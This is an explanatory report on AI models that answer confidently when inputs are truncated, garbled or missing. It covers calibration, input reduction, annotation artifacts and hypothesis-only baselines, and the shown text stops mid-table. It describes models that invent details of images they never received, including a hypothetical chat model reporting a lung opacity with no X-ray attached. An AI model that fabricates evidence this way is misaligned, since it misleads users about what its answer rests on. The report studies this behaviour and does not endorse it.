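# Confident answers to incomplete or meaningless inputs: what they show about shortcuts, calibration and honesty in AI models

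## What it means for a model to be confident about an incomplete input

AI models often answer questions even when the words, passage or picture a person would need are missing, and their confidence may not drop at all. Researchers have documented this in small language classifiers since 2018 and, more recently, in chat models that accept images. It matters for understanding how a model arrives at its answers, and for anyone relying on those answers, who gets no warning that something was missing.

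An early example comes from *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018). The researchers gave a reading-comprehension model a passage about Nikola Tesla, who took 100,000 dollars from John Jacob Astor IV to develop a lighting system but spent it on experiments in Colorado Springs. When asked what Tesla spent Astor's money on, the model answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a probability of 0.78. When the researchers cut the question down to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a probability of 0.91.

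In this report, an input is degenerate if it is so damaged or incomplete that a competent person would say it supports no particular answer. The question "Did" is an example. Many incomplete inputs are not degenerate. "What did Tesla spend money on" is missing a word, but any reader of the passage can still answer it.

### Where the number comes from

The Tesla model is a classifier, a program that chooses among a fixed set of options. It gives each option a raw score, which can be any number, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For options with scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of option k is

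p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose a model gives three labels scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) follows the usual practice of taking the highest probability as the model's confidence, which here is 0.67. If every score doubles, the ranking stays the same but the confidence rises to 0.87.

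The model's probabilities add up to one whatever the input is, and none goes to the possibility that the question makes no sense unless the designers add an option for it. The model could still spread its probability evenly across the options, which would be a reasonable response to "did", but ordinary training doesn't teach it to, because training rewards probability placed on the right answer to a well-formed question. Feng and colleagues point out that nobody had trained their model to lower its confidence on meaningless inputs.

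A chat model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a short list of options, so anyone who wants a confidence figure has to extract one. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested 27 methods of doing this on medical diagnosis. The methods fall into three groups.

One family of methods combines the probabilities a model assigns to each token it writes, for instance by averaging them. Ren and colleagues show how this can mislead. In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which splits into five tokens. It was very unsure about the first, "Ant", but the rest followed almost automatically, so the average was 0.754, much of which reflects confidence about spelling. The measured confidence also depends on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026)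 held each answer fixed and measured its token probability in different contexts, using five open models and four question sets. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 inside the prompt that had produced the answer.

Another way to measure confidence is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness, and count how often the answers agree. This works even when a company hides its model's probabilities. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives the intuition that a confident model should give stable answers. But a model can be consistently wrong. Fever alone could mean flu, a cold or pneumonia, and Ren and colleagues describe a model that keeps answering flu because flu is common. Missing information need not make the answers vary, which is a problem when using this method to study incomplete inputs.

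The remaining method is to ask the model. Kim and Kang's prompt requests "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". Some evidence suggests that the reply reflects more than the token probabilities. In experiments on three open models, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that the models form an internal assessment of an answer around the time they write it, and retrieve that assessment when asked for a number. The assessment can be wrong. The different methods can also give different results for the same answer, so a report that a model was "90% confident" is incomplete unless it says which method was used.

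### Three tasks with two-part inputs

Much of the early evidence comes from three tasks.

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a dataset of 570,152 such sentence pairs. Online workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the sample sentences described animals outdoors, puppies chasing a stick and pets sitting on a couch. Workers therefore wrote every hypothesis to fit a particular label. The labels are balanced,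 so blind guessing is right about a third of the time.

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is the standard early dataset for questions about a passage. It contains 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. For example, a model asked what causes precipitation to fall should select the word "gravity". The passage always contains the answer by design, so a model trained on this data gets no practice with questions the passage doesn't answer.

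Questions about images come from *VQA* (visual question answering), for which Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) gathered about 760,000 questions on 204,721 photographs and 50,000 clip-art scenes, with ten people answering each question. They told the question writers to stump an imaginary "smart robot" and to ask only things that require the image, such as what a person's mustache is made of. They also had people answer without seeing the image, and used those guesses as plausible wrong options in a multiple-choice version. So they already had some idea that questions can give their answers away.

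These tasks are convenient because each input has two parts. An experimenter can damage the question or hypothesis and leave the passage, premise or image intact, and it is then fairly obvious when too little remains to support an answer.

### Calibration in plain words

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives ten answers, each with 80% confidence, about eight should be right. If only five are right, it is overconfident, and if all ten are right, it may be underconfident, though with ten answers the difference could easily be due to chance.

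Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so the single 0.91 on "did" can't be well or badly calibrated by itself. Calibration also doesn't require skill. A program that ignores both SNLI sentences, always answers "entailment" and always reports one-third confidence is useless but almost perfectly calibrated.

A model's confidence can also be informative when it is far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It settled far fewer than its probabilities implied, but the ones it did settle tended to be those it had given higher probabilities.

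Current models can also report that they are guessing, at least when asked for a numerical confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 models. Fifty of the questions were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. On these, the stronger models defaulted to 25% confidence, the correct figure for a blind guess among four options, although they were right more often than that. However, these questions were complete, and lacking a fact about the world is different from lacking half the question.

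### Ways of spoiling an input

Researchers make inputs incomplete or meaningless by deleting words, withholding a whole part, or replacing that part with something else. Results from one method don't carry over neatly to the others.

In input reduction, Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word, checking each time that the prediction was unchanged. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, deleted words by part of speech, regardless of the effect on the answer. They removed articles and prepositions first, then everything except nouns, verbs and numbers, then the verbs too. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy fell as more words were removed. The limit on response length also shrank, from 400 tokens to 20, so part of the collapse at the harshest level may come from lack of room to answer. These results don't refute the 2018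 result, because input reduction searches for a fragment that preserves the answer and the grammatical filter does not. The "did" case is good evidence that such fragments exist, but it is poor evidence about what an arbitrary deletion will do.

Withholding can remove the premise, the passage, the question or the image altogether. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro about images that nobody had attached. The models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, and the researchers call such answers mirages. Withholding can also be partial. Ren and colleagues released 1%, 20% and so on up to 100% of a patient's information, and diagnostic accuracy rose roughly in a straight line. Early on, a diagnosis may be only one of several that fit everything the patient has mentioned. Ren and colleagues conclude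 that a confidence estimate should also reflect whether the information is sufficient, which the existing methods they tested do not assess.

Substitution replaces the missing part of an input with noise, a blank or an unrelated item. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked four fairly small open models to classify mammograms, then swapped the mammogram for an unrelated photograph or a blank gray image, or left it out. The models' stated confidence did not fall. Every question included a "None of the above" option so that the format would not force a model into an arbitrary wrong answer.

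*Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) objects to using blank and absent images as tests because they are artificial and have no valid answer to compare against. It proposes using a real image for which the same question has a different answer. This is a good test of grounding, which is how much an answer changes when the relevant evidence changes. It can't replace tests that use blank, absent or irrelevant images, though, because those call for different behaviour. A model should change its reading when given a mammogram with different findings, but it should decline to give a reading when given a photograph of a street.

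### Shortcut, calibration and honesty

The "did" result raises three separate questions. Did the model use a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the test data but isn't the ability the test's designers meant to measure? Does its confidence match its accuracy? Is its answer honest about the evidence behind it? The answer to one doesn't settle the others, and taking the result as proof that the model never really read the question conflates them.

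Feng and colleagues' data suggest that a model's calibration can hold steady even when it plainly isn't using the words a person would need. Input reduction stops before the answer changes, so the model is as accurate on the reduced questions as on the full ones. Its confidence dips slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rises on VQA. Scored against the original answers, then, the model should be about as well calibrated on the fragments as on the full questions. But the original answer may not be a fair standard once the question has lost its meaning. Feng and colleagues treat the high confidence as the fault, and they blame it mainly on training that produces poor estimates of uncertainty, more than on biases in the datasets.

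Honesty is hardly an issue for that model, which outputs a span of text and some probabilities without making any claim about what it read, but it is an issue for a chat model. Suppose a chat model is asked 100 times whether a chest X-ray shows some abnormality, no X-ray is ever attached, and the correct answer is yes in 70 cases. Each time, the model answers that yes, there is an opacity in the lower left lung, and that it is 70% confident. Its "yes" is correct 70 times, so it is perfectly calibrated on these questions, even though it relied on how such questions usually turn out and described images it never received.

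Now suppose the model replies that no image came through, but that the answer to questions like this is usually yes, so it guesses yes with 70% confidence. The shortcut and the calibration are the same as before, but this answer is honest about its evidence. If the model instead stated 99% confidence, its account of the evidence would still be true, but it would be badly overconfident. An engineer could correct the overconfidence by rescaling the stated confidence, but that would not remove the opacity invented in the earlier reply.

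## Deleting words until the question is nonsense

Before anyone tried degenerate inputs on text, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the name "rubbish class examples" for inputs that a person would place in none of an image classifier's categories. They wrote that a good classifier would give every category a probability near zero if it has a separate yes-or-no output for each, and would otherwise spread its probability almost evenly across them.

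This definition depends on human judgement, and an input that people find meaningless may still hold information about the answer. *Fooling Examples*, a paper on unrecognisable images, distinguishes between the two properties. Its formal definitions use one function for the label people would give an image and another for the label an idealised judge, or oracle, would give. Either function can return "unrecognizable", but the oracle knows at least as many categories as people do, so it could recognise something in an image that no person can. Most of the experiments below show only that people find the inputs meaningless, and some of those inputs do hold information about the answer.

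### How input reduction works

Input reduction, the procedure that produced the one-word question "did", needs a way to decide which word matters least. Feng and colleagues measure the importance of a word xᵢ in an input x by how much confidence the model loses without it:

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

Here y is the model's answer to the full input, and f(y | x) is the probability it assigns to that answer. If the probability is 0.80 with a word and 0.65 without it, the word's importance is 0.15. Importance can be negative, meaning that removing the word makes the model more confident in its answer.

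Scoring a twelve-word question this way takes twelve runs of the model, each with a different word left out, and the remaining words have to be scored again after every deletion. Feng and colleagues used a faster estimate. A network represents each word by a list of numbers, its embedding, and the gradient measures how quickly the answer's probability would change if each of those numbers changed a little. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products (a dot product) gives roughly how much the probability would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, which stands in for deleting the word. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the scores for all the words. The estimate assumes that the probability changes in a straight line, which may not be true, so it could be wrong, but Feng and colleagues report that it selected the same words for removal as the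 exhaustive method.

The rest is a loop:

1. Score every word that is left.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on the remainder. If its answer is the same as before, go back to step 1. If not, put the last word back and stop.

The correct answer plays no part in this. The loop preserves whatever the model answered to begin with, right or wrong.

Always deleting the single lowest-scoring word can miss shorter fragments, because one deletion may rule out a better one later. Feng and colleagues therefore added beam search, which keeps several partly reduced versions going at once. At each step, the search can delete any of the five lowest-scoring words. Once fewer than eight words remain, the number of candidates drops to L − 3, where L is the number of words left, with a minimum of one.

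Because the loop checks only the answer, it can end on a fragment that leaves the model unsure. But at each step it favours deletions that reduce confidence only slightly. Some of the confidence on the final fragments therefore comes from the search itself, and their average confidence will be higher than that of fragments chosen without regard to confidence.

### What the search left behind

Feng and colleagues shortened only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the hypothesis in SNLI. On SQuAD, the model had to keep selecting exactly the same stretch of text. The shortened texts averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. The researchers report similar results for judging the sentiment of reviews and answering quiz questions, two tasks where the input is a single text.

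In one SQuAD passage, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practiced at Stanford University. The model predicts the answer's start and end separately, then picks the stretch of text with the highest product of the two probabilities. It answered "Stanford University" at every step as words were deleted from the question.

| Question | Start | End | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
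| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

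"Broncos" was the least important word to the model in the original question, so it was deleted first. Without it, nobody can tell which team the question is about, yet the model's confidence did not fall. This step is the most damaging for the model, more so than the later gibberish, because a single deletion made a well-formed question unanswerable. Feng and colleagues point out that a list of the words that mattered to the model would have left out "Broncos", and that the omission would have reflected a flaw in the model rather than an error in the list.

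In the last row, deleting "Where" cut the product from 0.84 to 0.20. The model was evidently using that word, probably as a sign that the answer should be a place. The word "practice" also remained to the end, and the passage says that the Broncos "practiced at" Stanford, whereas the Panthers "used" a facility. A person forced to guess might lean towards Stanford for the same reason, though hardly with 80% confidence.

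The surviving words don't reliably show what the model relied on in the full question. In another SQuAD example, about a coffee company that won a free commercial, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, after the loop had deleted just one other word. A word's importance depends on which other words remain, so a word can survive because of the order in which the loop deleted the others.

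Some fragments support a different answer from the one the model gave. For the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street", the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" was reduced to "dancing", and the model still answered "contradiction", though its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706. If "dancing" alone supports any label, it is entailment, since the people in the premise are dancing. On VQA, "What color is the flower?" was reduced to "flower?", and the model still answered "yellow", with a confidence of 0.819 instead of 0.827. This answer is less absurd, because colour is one of the few things anyone would ask about a flower.

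### Whether people could still answer

To test whether people could make sense of the fragments, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. They gave the full versions to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. Both groups also saw the intact passage, premise or photograph. In a separate test, workers chose between two shortened versions of the same example, one produced by input reduction and the other by deleting words at random until it was the same length.

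| Task | Human score, full input | Human score, reduced input | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

The SQuAD scores give partial credit for overlapping words, and the other scores are percentages correct. The models would score 100% on these examples in both columns, because the researchers chose examples the models got right and the procedure preserves the answer.

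People did much worse on the fragments than on the full sentences, averaging 47% across the three labels against 69%, so the fragments were generally poor evidence. But people still got some information from those one or two words, since always giving the same label regardless of the fragment would average 33%, as would any mixture of such habits. On contradiction items, they chose the right label 60.60% of the time. That score could reflect a habit of answering "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis makes no sense, which would also fit the low score on entailment, but such a habit can't explain the average across all three labels.

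The preferences in the last column are close to an even split, which is why Feng and colleagues say the fragments look almost random to people. The comparison measures only how the fragments look, not whether the model would have stayed confident on the randomly shortened versions.

Feng and colleagues also tested the fragments on a second model with a different design. Given 50 reduced SNLI inputs from each class, it made the same prediction as the first model 81.3% of the time, far above chance with three labels. The effect therefore isn't a quirk of one set of weights, and the most likely common factor is the training data.

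### Static, word salad and masked pictures

In the earliest version of this result, Goodfellow and colleagues gave 10,000 images of random noise to networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, without searching for images that would fool them. They counted an error whenever a network gave any digit a probability above 0.5. A network with a softmax output made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A similar network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, made the error on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images, with 84.4% confidence.

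They also replaced the digit network's softmax with ten independent outputs, so it could reject every digit. Errors fell to 68%, with an average confidence of 87.9%. Forcing the probabilities to add up to one is therefore part of the problem, but a network that can reject every digit may still pick one.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for unrecognisable images that a network would classify with high confidence. The algorithm makes random changes to a population of images and keeps those that the network assigns to some class with the highest confidence so far. On digits, every run produced unrecognisable images with at least 99.99% confidence in fewer than 50 generations. ImageNet, with 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder. Changing pixels one by one gave a median confidence of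 only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. A second method, which evolved regular patterns instead of separate pixels, raised the median to 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

The regular patterns often contained features of the class. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues note that the search only had to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not the whole object. When they removed some of the repeated elements from an image, confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that the network was adding up local evidence regardless of whether it formed a plausible object.

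For text, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, applied fixed transformations to whole datasets instead of searching for changes that would preserve the answer. They called a transformation destructive if it leaves an input with no correct label, and devised nine. Four rearrange words, for instance by sorting them alphabetically or shuffling them until no two neighbours remain together. Another four delete, repeat or replace the half of the words with the lowest importance scores, or cut one text in a pair down to a single word copied from the other. The ninth uses a crude translation system to generate text with the word statistics of a given label.

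Their main model was RoBERTa, a widely used language model at the time, which they trained on five datasets covering inference, paraphrase detection and sentiment. One hypothesis read "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past." When its words were sorted alphabetically, it became "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the", and the model's probability for entailment fell from 0.99 to 0.97. Across MNLI, an inference dataset like SNLI but with more varied sources, the model kept its prediction on 79.1% of the sorted hypotheses. Deleting the less important half of the words left 69.4% of predictions unchanged, where chance is 33.3%. The model's average confidence was 94.63% on the damaged inputs and 98.27% on intact ones.

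Crowd workers judged 80% to 100% of the transformed texts incomprehensible, depending on the transformation, compared with 7.83% of the untouched texts. Gupta and colleagues also asked workers to reconstruct the text as best they could and do the inference task anyway. The workers chose the right label for 35% of the transformed inputs and 77% of the untouched ones.

The 35% figure pools all nine transformations, which differ a great deal, so it doesn't prove that nothing was left in every case. Cutting a hypothesis to one word removes almost everything, while sorting a sentence changes only the order of its words. One sentiment example, a review saying that a film "won't do much to enhance the franchise", still contains "n't", "much", "enhance" and "franchise" after sorting, and most readers would guess that the reviewer wasn't pleased. The model labelled the sorted version negative with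 99.92% confidence, which is too high, but the remaining words give some basis for the label.

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) applied roughly the same method to images that Feng and colleagues had applied to questions. They blanked out the least useful pixels of CIFAR-10 images until 5% remained, about 50 pixels per image. Three standard networks, trained on whole images, classified these remnants almost as well as the originals, and all three were slightly more confident on the remnants. One network scored 92.48% on the remnants and 92.52% on the full images. Four people who tried to classify similar remnants got 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people on whole images.

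Carter and colleagues also tested randomly chosen pixels, a comparison the text experiment lacked. When they kept a random 5% of the pixels, the same networks fell to about 10% accuracy, so these networks' high accuracy on a small part of the image depends on which pixels are kept. The selected pixels also transferred badly between networks. One network classified them with 94.8% accuracy, but three others reached only 25.8% to 29.2%, including a second copy of the same design trained from a different random start. Feng and colleagues found much higher agreement, 81.3%, between two text models. The measures and the number of classes differ, but one plausible reason for the gap is that 50 pixels can encode a class in many ways, while a one-word hypothesis leaves little room for two models to differ.

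### Nonsense to people, legible to a model

All these studies treat an input as meaningless if people can't make sense of it, but a network may be better than people at finding the information in an image or a string of text. If so, a confident answer to apparent nonsense could be well founded.

The standard may also be too harsh on people. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people 48 of the evolved patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had called unrecognisable. Each pattern came with two labels, the network's own and one taken at random from the other images. People picked the network's label 74% of the time. The result held when participants could choose from all 48 labels, and when the instruction was simply to say what the picture was. Even with images that look like television static, 81% of people matched labels to images better than chance.

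A later paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disputes the size of the effect. It describes the agreement as weak and highly variable, and attributes it to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of options. Controlling for those factors reduced agreement to near chance. The two accounts are closer than they sound, because an orange blob is slightly better evidence for "bagel" than for "pinwheel", and a person can use that in a forced choice while still correctly saying that the picture doesn't show a bagel. The network's error in these cases is giving an answer 99% confidence on so little evidence.

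Carter and colleagues make a stronger case that images can contain information people don't see. They trained new networks on only the 5% remnants and tested them on remnants of new images. Accuracy was between 92.49% and 94.96%, about the same as with whole images. They conclude that the remnants contain real statistical patterns of the dataset, and that miscalibration alone can't explain the networks' confidence.

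The same was true on ImageNet, where the Inception v3 network needed on average only 9% of an image to be at least 90% confident. These pixels clustered along the borders, away from the object. For a pizza they showed the edge of the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they showed sky. A network trained on only 10% of each image's pixels got 71.4% of new images right, compared with about 77% for the original network on full images.

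The high accuracy after retraining may come partly from how the pixels were chosen. A network that had seen the whole image chose which ones to keep, so the choice itself may reveal that network's answer. Carter and colleagues' experiment with random pixels avoids this problem. Networks trained and tested on a random 5% of each CIFAR-10 image were right 50% to 54% of the time, about five times the rate of blind guessing. Since the choice of pixels could not have revealed the answer, the information must have been in the pixels themselves, even though a person would find such an image meaningless.

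The most direct challenge in language is a study by Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They set out to build strings that look like garbage but still convey a given sentence. Their search starts with the sentence's words in shuffled order, with exclamation marks added. It then swaps one token at a time, keeping the version from which two small open models are most likely to reconstruct the original sentence. For a sentence about a 20% rise in the stock price of a company called GoldMine, the result is a mix of code fragments, brackets and bits of foreign words.

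They then gave such strings to other models as background, with a question in normal English. One test used facts about invented entities, so models couldn't answer from memory. The other used 100 easy arithmetic problems. Five models not used in the search, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, averaged 98% on the first test with normal text and 80% with the strings, or 82.0% of normal accuracy. On arithmetic, they fell from 88% to 54%, or 61.6% of normal. The shuffled starting text gave only 54% and 27%, so the search had added something that models could use.

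To see how the models managed this, Duan and colleagues removed tokens one at a time and measured the change in the model's internal state. The tokens whose removal changed it most were mainly those that also occur in the original sentence. The internal representation of the string moved closer to that of the normal sentence as the model read the question, particularly at the words related to it. The models seem to pick out the keywords and use the question to work out their arrangement.

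A patient person could do some of that, because the GoldMine string still contains "stock", "price", "last" and "20%". Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings inevitably keep tokens from the original, and that performance was much worse when they excluded those tokens. The study shows that text can look like noise and still carry a message. It doesn't support the idea that "did" carried one, because Duan and colleagues built their strings to preserve the meaning, whereas input reduction preserves only the answer.

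*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) helps distinguish damage that hides information from damage that destroys it. The study trained versions of BERT, a language model related to RoBERTa, on text with scrambled words. When only the inner letters of each word were scrambled, the model came close to one trained on clean text, and longer training could improve it further. If more training can close the gap, the information was still in the text. Scrambling all the letters in each word caused a real loss.

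### Shorter prompts, missing nouns and odd sentences

Current chat models can also do without much of the text in their prompts. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applied a search much like input reduction to prompts that contain worked examples, deleting text for as long as the content of the output stayed the same. Across twelve combinations of model and randomness setting, the search removed 65.3% of the characters on average, leaving text that can look broken but still produces the same content. It removed the most for models with around 70 billion parameters, up to 87.3% in one case, and averaged 51.7% for one with 8 billion. Worked examples are repetitive, and a large model may already be able to do the task they illustrate.

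Juston, Karim and colleagues (*Prompt Minimization*, 2026) had language models rewrite 60 long prompts as briefly as possible. Depending on the method, the new prompts were between 4% and 25% of the original length, and an automatic measure put the similarity of the outputs at 0.88 to 0.90, where identical texts score 1. The similarity barely changes between the mildest and the most drastic compression, which makes the measure suspect. The original prompts averaged 128 words, and 4% of that is about five words, enough to name the topic of a request but not to include the personal details or constraints that a long one usually contains. Juston and colleagues warn that the measure may miss nuances, and that a prompt that reproduces one output may fail when the task changes slightly.

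Deleting words by a fixed rule hurts accuracy much more. When Adeyemi and colleagues deleted words by part of speech, GPT-5.4's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 90.8% to 41.5% with only nouns, verbs and numbers left, and to 18.9% when the verbs were removed too. This is because, without verbs, a problem in which someone buys six apples is reduced to the same words as one in which someone sells six apples.

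The same deletion can do very different damage in different datasets. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed every noun from two inference datasets and tested eight current language models, along with older networks. They measured how much of a model's advantage over chance survived:

R = 100 × (damaged accuracy − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

A model that falls from 90% to 60% on a three-way task, for example, keeps 47% of its advantage over chance. On MNLI, the systems that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72%. On ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool strong models, they kept 14% to 29%. GPT-4o kept 56% on MNLI and 26% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly equal shares, 43% and 38%, though on just 400 items per task.

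The models might have memorised MNLI, which has been online for years. To check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had other models write new items from recent Wikipedia text and kept only those that human volunteers labelled as intended. All eight language models lost less of their performance when nouns were removed from items in MNLI's style than from items written to avoid its telltale wording. So memorisation isn't needed to explain the difference. How much a sentence without nouns reveals about the label depends on how people wrote the dataset.

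Models also tend to default to one label when the nouns are deleted. Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same label to at least 96% of the damaged items in three of the datasets. Defaulting lowers its accuracy by more than the lost information would, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis correct for this where they can. Some answers also stay the same after a deletion because the model gives that answer to nearly every damaged item.

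Even human judgments of nonsense are less stable than the definition suggests. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (Olsen and Padó, 2026) used 200 sentences from five collections of deviant or implausible English to distinguish pure nonsense, which no situation could make meaningful, from sentences that are merely odd. Raters scored each sentence alone and then after a short context that a language model had written for it. They judged 45.5% of the sentences to be purely nonsensical on their own, and 24.5% in context. Context did not make "Every eggplant wasn't dropping by every mall" meaningful. But "The thunderstorm runs the portrait", which both raters had given the lowest score of 1 out of 7, rose to 6 when the context described lightning that made the figures in a portrait seem to run.

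Agreement between the raters was statistically significant but weak, with a rank correlation of 0.164. Two competent people will often disagree about whether a sentence means anything, which is a problem for experiments that ask people to rate how meaningful a text looks, as Gupta and colleagues did in their first test. It's less of a problem for Feng and colleagues, whose workers had the passage or picture in front of them and had to give an answer that someone could mark right or wrong.

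### Inputs that are empty for any reader

The Broncos example suggests a test that doesn't depend on who is reading. If the question had been "Where did the Panthers practice for the Super Bowl?", the answer would be San Jose State. Without the team names, the Panthers and Broncos questions are identical. No person or model can tell from the remaining words which team the writer meant, so no single answer can be right for both questions.

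The same reasoning justifies confident answers to many of the stranger inputs. The words of a sorted sentence usually fit together in only one sensible way, though "the dog bit the man" is an exception. A different fact about GoldMine would have led to a different garbled string. These inputs contain more information than the shortened football question, even though they look more garbled.

Only the part of the definition about missing content still applies. An input is degenerate when inputs with different correct answers could have been reduced to it, and nothing left in it makes one answer much more likely than the others. Strangeness is only a hint that an input is degenerate. Human judgement is still a practical way to find such inputs in text, provided the person tries to answer with the rest of the input in view. It works less well for scattered pixels, where a network can use patterns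 that no viewer would notice.

The condition about likelihood is the hard one to check, because it depends on facts that aren't in the input. If people who write questions about that passage ask about the Broncos four times out of five, then a probability of 0.8 for Stanford University is right for the question that names no team. A model trained on tens of thousands of questions by the same kind of writers might have learned this pattern, although no one could know it from reading that question alone.

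## Annotation artifacts and tests that withhold part of the input

People who write test items have habits, and a model trained on thousands of their items can learn those habits instead of the task. The best-known case is SNLI, for which online workers wrote sentences to fit given labels. One premise was "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For a sentence that had to be true, a worker generalised, writing "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For one that might be true, the worker added a purpose, as in "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." For one that had to be false, the worker used a negation, writing "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

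Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used this item to illustrate what they called annotation artifacts, patterns that come from how the writing task was set up and help predict the label. Across SNLI, they found that generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" point to entailment, descriptive words such as "tall" and "sad" to neutral, and "nobody" and "no" to contradiction. "Sleeping" also points to contradiction, because a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the caption describes. "Cat" does too, probably because many of the photos show dogs. Length is also a clue, since half of the hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

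Gururangan and colleagues think the sample sentences in the instructions primed workers to adopt some of these habits. The samples, about two dogs in a field, included "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick".

Someone who checks the items one at a time won't notice the problem, because it is in the proportions across the dataset and each item can still be correct. For example, a dog is an animal, and a woman who takes no money isn't selling anything.

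### Training a model on half of each example

The usual way to look for artifacts is a partial-input baseline. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe four steps:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep, such as the hypothesis.
2. Remove the rest from every example, whether it is for training or for testing.
3. Train a fresh model on what remains, with the original labels.
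4. Measure its accuracy on the cut-down test set.

The natural comparison is with a program that always gives the most common label, which scores 34.3% on SNLI.

The retraining in step 3 makes this a different kind of test from input reduction. Input reduction takes a model trained on whole questions and gives it a fragment unlike anything in its training, so the result is evidence about that model. A partial-input baseline is trained only on cut-down examples, so the test inputs resemble its training data. Its score measures how well the remaining part of the input predicts the label, which is a property of the dataset. Carter and colleagues used the same logic when they trained new networks on 5% of each image's pixels.

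### How much one half gave away

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly from the hypothesis alone. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% on sentences from the same genres as its training data and 52.3% on other genres, while always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

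Guessing accounts for part of the 67.0%, so the figure doesn't mean that two thirds of the hypotheses contain a clue. A model that could reliably label half of the items and guessed at the rest would score about the same.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

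| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
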